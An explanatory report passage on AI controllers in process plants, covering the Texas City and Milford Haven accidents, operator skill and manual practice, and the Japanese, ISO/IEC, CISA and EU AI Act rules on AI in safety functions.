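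The experiments are still useful because they show that engineering students can look straight at contradictory readings and miss them, even after being warned about an aid. Operators on a night shift may do the same, but finding out how often requires evidence from plants.

### Texas City, 2005

Accident investigations provide some of that evidence, although they cover only cases that went badly wrong. The CSB report on Texas City, where operators overfilled a distillation column during start-up, describes both manual control and supervision in unusual detail, although no AI was involved.

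The start-up procedure required operators to switch on the column's automatic level controller with a setpoint of 50%, so that liquid would flow out to storage. Instead, the operator at the control board closed the outlet valve by hand, partly because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full.

The level reading was false, but it stayed between 97% and 78% throughout the morning. At those readings, a working controller with a setpoint of 50% would have opened the outlet to lower the level. Ordinary automatic control would probably have prevented the column from overfilling, even with the faulty instrument. This is strong evidence for the view that automation removes dangerous manual work.

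The operator who made the mistake of closing the valve had six years' experience at the board, including four start-ups in the previous five years. Crews commonly ran the level high because losing the liquid could damage a furnace. In 15 of the 19 previous start-ups, the level had risen above the range of the instrument, and in eight it had stayed there for more than an hour.

This suggests that practice alone does not keep operators safe. The crews had plenty of practice, but they had learned from it to fear a low level and tolerate a high one. Bainbridge had argued that operators learn through use and feedback, and nothing had happened in those earlier start-ups to warn the crews that their habit was dangerous.

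*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's paper, argues that variation in how people work is an indispensable asset, and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. The Texas City accident supports this only in part. The crews may well have protected the furnace in earlier start-ups by departing from the procedure, but the same habit helped to flood the column in 2005.

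The operators also supervised badly, though individual carelessness had little to do with it. Flow into the unit and flow out of it appeared on different screens, and the system did not calculate the difference. One high-level alarm had been active since 3:09 a.m., but crews expected that alarm during start-ups, so it gave them no useful warning. A second alarm failed to sound, and the operator took this as confirmation that the level was falling.

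The same operator was also running two other units. BP's assessment was that steady operation of all three took 10.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift, leaving 1.5 hours for anything unusual. Reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second board operator for start-ups. The operator had also worked 29 consecutive 12-hour days, and the CSB estimated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep over that time. Fatigue makes people focus on one symptom, and the crew kept trying to relieve the pressure without asking what was causing it.

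The operator opened the column's outlet too late. Liquid began to leave at 12:59 p.m., about three hours after the start-up had resumed. The hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which helped to expand the column's contents. Fifteen minutes later the column overflowed. Opening the outlet would have been the right action in the morning, but nobody realised that by early afternoon the crew also needed to stop the feed.

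The operators had no simulator on which to practise for this. Between 1998 and 2004 the training department's budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and its staff from 28 to 8, and computer lessons that mostly tested facts replaced classroom teaching. An AI controller could have taken over much of the operator's routine work, but a company that cut training spending like this might well have used the AI to justify further cuts.

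### Milford Haven, 1994

The accident at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, resembled the one at Texas City, but the Milford Haven operators were dealing with a plant upset rather than a start-up. According to the CSB, liquid flowed into a distillation column for several hours while its outlet was shut. A pipe on the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, then failed and released flammable hydrocarbons.

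Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated the accident. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, records that a control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the operators faced so many alarms that they responded less effectively. The refinery also tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down.

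Milford Haven is the better example of failed supervision. The operators depended on information from the control system, some of it was wrong, and the alarms made it harder to find out which part. An AI reading the same instruments would have received the same false valve position. It might have detected that the flows did not add up, which neither the operators nor the control system did, but only if its designers had trained it to compare flows.

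IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws the lesson that a plant should have no more alarms than its board operator can effectively monitor, with the necessary response to each one written down. That would help an operator supervising AI as much as one supervising ordinary control loops. According to the CSB, the British investigators also recommended a device that automatically shuts off a column's feed to prevent overfilling. If its level sensor had been separate from the faulty instruments, such a device would have worked at both refineries whether or not anyone understood the problem. It is also much simpler than an AI controller, so the two accidents support automatic protection more than autonomy.

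### How operators limit APC

Operators have had far longer to get used to advanced process control (APC) than to any learned controller. If they distrust APC, they can switch it off. They can also leave it on but narrow the range in which it may act, which is harder for managers to see.

Suppose an APC system on the example column may set the steam flow anywhere between 8 and 12 tonnes an hour. After a bad night, an operator narrows the range to between 9.8 and 10.2. The system still counts as in service, but it has only a tenth of its former range:

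(10.2 − 9.8) / (12 − 8) = 0.1

An operating rate can therefore exaggerate how much authority a controller has. The rate of more than 95% reported for Yokkaichi has this weakness.

Operators have good and bad reasons for limiting what a controller does. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with the importance of skill. Operators who practise manual control know they can take over, and their standing at work depends partly on being able to. Switching to manual at night may have been a sensible way for them to practise, though the managers would have seen only the lost efficiency.

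One study that Bainbridge quotes found that people left most of the work to the computer when their workload was light, and overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy. If plant operators do the same, they will take control back during upsets, when they have the least time to do the controller's job.

Another cause is that an APC system can get worse after installation, because its model goes out of date as equipment wears or engineers modify the plant. Suppose the model predicts that an extra tonne of steam raises a temperature by 3°C, and the temperature is 6°C too low. A simple controller that tries to correct the whole error at once adds 2 tonnes. If the true response has risen to 7°C per tonne, the temperature rises by 14°C and ends 8°C too high. The next correction leaves it almost 11°C too low, and the swings keep growing.

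Real systems correct errors more cautiously, so their performance usually deteriorates less sharply. But an operator who sees the temperature swinging has good reason to narrow the limits, and the plant then loses some of the savings that paid for the system. Unless an engineer updates the model, the operator has little reason to widen the limits again.

Ordinary control loops show the same pattern on a larger scale. David Ender found many loops in manual, and Kano and Ogawa described badly tuned ones at a monomer plant. These findings suggest that much manual work comes from poor automation. This partly supports the suppliers' argument, because better automation can remove that work. It also means that a learned controller, like an APC model, needs maintenance for as long as the plant uses it.

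### Fewer errors against less practice

The case for taking manual work away from operators is strongest for routine operation. In the experiments, people fairly consistently performed better with automation that worked, and Texas City shows that even experienced people can make serious mistakes when they control a level by hand. Good automation need not make the job worse either. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study in which operators of easily controlled processes reported less stress and better health, whether the control was manual or automatic. Operators with more varied activities also had a stronger sense of achievement.

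The evidence that autonomy erodes skill is less direct. Bainbridge's reasoning is persuasive, and the studies it draws on show that experienced operators control a process more smoothly than beginners. But the Berlin experiment lasted only two days, and the operators at Texas City had been controlling the column by hand. To measure any loss of skill, a company could test its operators on a simulator before an AI takes over their valves and every year afterwards. The tests would cost little compared with the project.

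Regular manual control would preserve some skill, but it competes with the figures that companies like to publish. If an AI runs for 95% of a 12-hour shift, operators have 36 minutes left for practice:

0.05 × 12 × 60 = 36

At Yokkaichi they had less than that on average, because the operating rate was above 95% and part of the remaining time was spent replacing the model. A plant that set aside an hour of every 12-hour shift for manual control could report an operating rate of at most about 92%. A manager judged on that rate would be tempted to cut the manual practice, even though it might make the plant safer.

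Operators also need less manual practice where a PID loop takes over from the AI than at Yokkaichi, where an operator has to. AI is most attractive at columns like Yokkaichi's, where ordinary control has failed, and operators at these columns most need to keep their manual skills.

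## Standards, laws and official guidance

A company must obey the ordinary law on industrial accidents whether a person, a PID loop or an AI controls a valve. In the European Union, for example, the Seveso III Directive requires operators of sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Official texts about AI in plants are newer, and most are advisory.

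### Japan's guidelines for plant AI

The most detailed text is *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The council, made up of the economy ministry (METI), the labour ministry and the fire agency, issued the guidelines in November 2020 and revised them in March 2021. One plant owner told the council that, without a way to assess AI, the company could trust it only with equipment that hardly mattered, where it might be of little use.

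Thirteen of the working group's 20 members came from companies that own plants or supply them. They included Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masutani of JSR, who set up the Yokkaichi trial, and staff of ENEOS and Preferred Networks. These companies had an interest in a procedure that their own projects could pass, but the group also included researchers from Japan's fire and workplace safety institutes.

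The Liaison Council divides the requirements into three layers. "Quality in use" is what the whole system must achieve for the people who use it, such as never pushing equipment beyond its safe limits. "External quality" is what the AI must do to make that possible, such as keeping its output within a certain range. "Internal quality" covers how engineers build and maintain the AI, including the training data, the tests and how they handle later changes to the plant.

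The middle layer sets how strict the work must be. Engineers grade the AI's safety role at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, according to the harm a wrong output could do and the degree to which a person stands between the output and the plant. In the table, "full assessment" means the company must carry out a formal safety integrity level (SIL) assessment or change the design.

| Worst result of a wrong output | AI acts directly | Operator confirms AI's decision | AI only informs operator |
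|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Other injury needing treatment, or damage of 10 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage under 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, if the people at risk can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
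| No injury, insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a wrong output on the example column could run the outlet pump dry, which would cost 3 million yen to repair and hurt nobody. An AI that only informs the operator is graded 0.1, and one that makes decisions for the operator to confirm is graded 0.2. If the AI moves the valve itself, the company needs the full assessment, which gives the AI a grade of 0.2 if the result is no SIL and 1 if it is SIL 1. The ministries do not allow an AI to carry a safety function of SIL 2 or higher, so a company with that result has to redesign the system.

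Engineers can lower the grade by adding protection outside the AI. If a separate, proven interlock stops the pump before any damage occurs, a wrong output has no significant consequence and the grade falls to 0, even under direct control. A monitor that corrects the AI's output can lower a grade of 0.2 to 0.1, but only if it runs continuously and was designed to functional safety standards. An ordinary limit on the valve opening in the distributed control system (DCS) may not qualify.

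The safety grade and a separate performance grade each set a required level of internal quality, and the stricter level applies. An AI with no safety role can therefore face demanding checks if the contract guarantees an energy saving. At the middle level, engineers must test the AI in conditions that simulate its actual use. At the highest level, they must test or formally verify the trained model in its actual environment. If the AI keeps learning in service, they must also have a mechanism that suspends updates when its quality drops.

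The ministries' guidance covers only wrong outputs from the AI, and excludes hardware failures, cyber security and operators' procedures. The ministries also tell companies to assess each AI component separately, but two agents could each pass and still cause problems together, as in the earlier amine example.

None of this guidance is binding on plants. The fire agency sent the revised guidelines to prefectures and fire departments in a circular, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), which it expressly issued as advice. Japan's general AI Guidelines for Business, which the government updated on 31 March 2026, are also voluntary. They appear in the OECD's AI policy database, in the entry *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドライン*.

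### The worked case on optimising operation

One of the ministries' five use cases closely matches the Yokkaichi column. A reinforcement-learning system calculates the best operating values for a plant and shows them to an operator, who decides whether to use them. The top layer's safety requirement is that the system must not cause conditions that exceed the equipment's safe limits. In the middle layer, this becomes a limit on the range of values the AI may propose. The case assumes that an independent interlock or shutdown system protects the plant, so the formal assessment gives no SIL and the AI's grade falls between 0 and 0.2.

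For the bottom layer, the Liaison Council lists checks that address several of the simulator weaknesses described earlier. Engineers should verify the simulator thoroughly, include disturbances such as weather in the data, and update the model whenever equipment or procedures change. They should also consider limiting the AI's output, because an optimiser that pushes conditions to their limit can make the plant less stable. The ministries require reinforcement-learning systems to be tested before they are used in plants, although some such systems elsewhere go into service untested and improve as they run.

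The council also published real examples in its *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), including one from Yokogawa and JSR. In that example, the system gives its values to an operator, who judges them from experience and decides what to do, but ten months later the AI at Yokkaichi was moving two valves itself.

That change moves the system from the right-hand column of the table to the left. If a wrong output could cause minor damage, the grade of 0.1 no longer applies and the company must do the full assessment. Yokogawa may well have repeated the assessment before the trial. But the published example covers only advisory use, so it is not evidence that direct control passed.

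In the same document, ENEOS and Preferred Networks described a more ambitious system, whose output acts directly on the plant, with interlocks and safety valves in place. Unlike JSR's example, theirs requires the AI to indicate when the plant has moved outside the conditions the AI was trained on. A plant could use this warning to limit when the AI may act, by handing control back to an operator. The companies don't describe what happens after the warning, and the council's summary gives no safety grades for either system.

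### AI inside a safety function and beside one

The Japanese limit of SIL 1 applies to AI that performs a safety function. A technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI and safety functions across all industries. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. Most deployments in this field belong to the second group, because an AI moves the valve and a conventional system trips the plant.

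ISO and IEC do not rule out AI in safety functions, but they distinguish between cases by how well people understand the process. Where a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the output, engineers can build a transparent model and show that it meets functional safety requirements. People often choose AI because no such model exists, and then compliance is hard to demonstrate. A butadiene column that neither PID control nor APC could control is probably closer to the second case.

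Rare conditions are a particular difficulty. A model trained mainly on common events can overlook extreme ones that matter more. Suppose freezing rain falls on a plant for 20 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A policy that fails in every one of those hours and works perfectly otherwise is still right 99.8% of the time:

1 − 20 / 8,760 ≈ 0.998

Continued learning in service can make this worse, because nearly all the new data come from normal operation. According to the ISO and IEC text, continuous learning also undermines verification, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. This is a strong argument for a fixed policy like the one at Yokkaichi.

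ISO and IEC discuss several measures, including a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits and mechanisms that detect when to switch away from the AI. These two resemble the range limits and fallbacks that control engineers already use.

The certification company Nemko points out that a technical report gives information and contains no requirements. It describes a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as forthcoming. As a technical specification, the successor could set requirements for customers to write into contracts. Until a company can cite such requirements, it has to either argue the safety case for each AI largely from scratch or keep AI out of its safety functions and rely on a separate safety instrumented system.

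### What the security agencies advise

Nine agencies from seven countries, led by America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary and covers power stations, waterworks and other infrastructure as well as process plants. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, including a DCS.

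The agencies tell owners to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", and warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Most of their examples for a plant's control layers give AI a limited role, such as detecting anomalies and alerting operators, but they also mention balancing loads and maintaining a safe state.

It is unclear what a human in the loop would do when an AI controls a valve. The AI on the laboratory water rig moved its valve every two seconds, or 21,600 times in a 12-hour shift, and nobody could approve each move. The agencies seem to accept that some systems will act without approval for every move, because they also suggest adding points where a person must step in, for example when a measurement passes a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. On the example column, the AI could run unattended while the level stays between 45% and 55%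 and need the operator's approval outside that range. This reading of the guidance is workable, but a strict regulator and an eager supplier could easily choose different ones.

CISA and its partners advise that every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise owners to set thresholds in advance for making the switch, include AI failure in their safety procedures and incident plans, and keep operators trained to run the equipment without AI.

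The agencies' firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments, because they can invent plausible but false information. Under this guidance, a language model could still summarise alarms for an operator, but it probably could not decide whether to shut down a furnace. Many uses fall between these two. For example, if a model diagnoses a fault and a tired operator follows the diagnosis, the operator has formally made the decision, but experiments with wrong diagnoses suggest that the model may largely have determined it.

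Some of the security advice suits an AI that monitors a plant better than one that controls it. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI no persistent inbound access. A monitoring system can work this way, but a controller has to send commands to the valves. The owner must therefore either run the controller inside the protected network, as happens when a supplier builds it into the DCS, or accept a permanent connection from outside.

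Some of CISA's other advice would help any plant with a learned controller. It recommends that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which of them moved a valve. It advises owners to ask suppliers for a way to switch off AI features, and for a warning if the supplier finds that its AI can take inappropriate action. It also advises owners to consider, before buying AI, whether an established technology would do the job.

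### When the EU treats a controller as a safety component

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding on companies. Its definition of AI includes systems that stay fixed after training, so it would cover a control policy like the one at Yokkaichi. It would not cover a PID loop with a rule written by engineers. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and an industrial controller can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

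An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is if it is a safety component of a product such as a machine or pressure vessel, or is itself such a product, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. For infrastructure, the list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

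Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The definition adopted in 2024 covers components that perform a safety function, such as a trip system, and components whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The second category could include an ordinary controller if its failure would be dangerous enough.

An AI might directly control the level in a distillation column at a chemical plant, holding it near 50%, while a separate safety system cuts the feed at 95% if the AI fails. This AI is probably not high-risk, even if it is allowed to move the valve through its full travel. Chemical production is not on the Annex III list, so only the product route could apply, and an owner who adds such software to an existing plant is not normally supplying it as a safety component of a certified vessel. If the owner gave the AI the job of cutting the feed at 95%, it would perform a safety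 function and the product route could apply.

Gas supply is on the list, so the classification of an AI that controls the pressure in a city's gas network depends on whether the AI is a safety component. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A gas network cannot function without pressure regulation, so on this reading the AI is an ordinary controller rather than a safety component.

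The definition itself, unlike the recital, suggests that the AI could be high-risk, because pipes or appliances could leak if it let the pressure rise too far and the separate shut-off valve failed. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot override the articles of a law, so the network's owner would be unwise to rely on the recital alone. A second AI that only monitors for excess pressure and closes a valve would almost certainly be high-risk.

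The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. In a process plant, the stop button would have to trigger the fallback, because just freezing the valve would not be enough.

The 2024 text applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Reports in July 2026 described an amendment on optimisation and automation systems, and new application dates. Companies should check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 dates or the two classifications above. An exemption for optimisation could settle the gas network's case, unless the exemption excluded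 systems whose failure endangers people.

### What companies still decide for themselves

No official text described here sets a figure for how far or how fast an AI may move a valve. Japan's ministries come closest by asking companies to keep the output within the equipment's safe range, but that range may be wide. If the column's feed valve can safely open fully for a short time, a limit of 100% could satisfy the guideline as well as one of 55%, though the column would fill much faster at 100%. The ministries' use case does not cover how fast the valve may move.

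Companies also have a wide choice of fallback, since the security agencies accept both manual control and a PID loop. The agencies recommend training but do not specify how many hours of manual practice an operator needs or how quickly someone must be able to take over.

Companies can also keep most of their answers private. The Liaison Council provides a template for recording an assessment, which a plant can show to regulators or neighbours but does not have to publish. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk infrastructure systems register them with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. A regulator may therefore learn what an AI is allowed to do at a particular valve while the public knows only what the company has announced.
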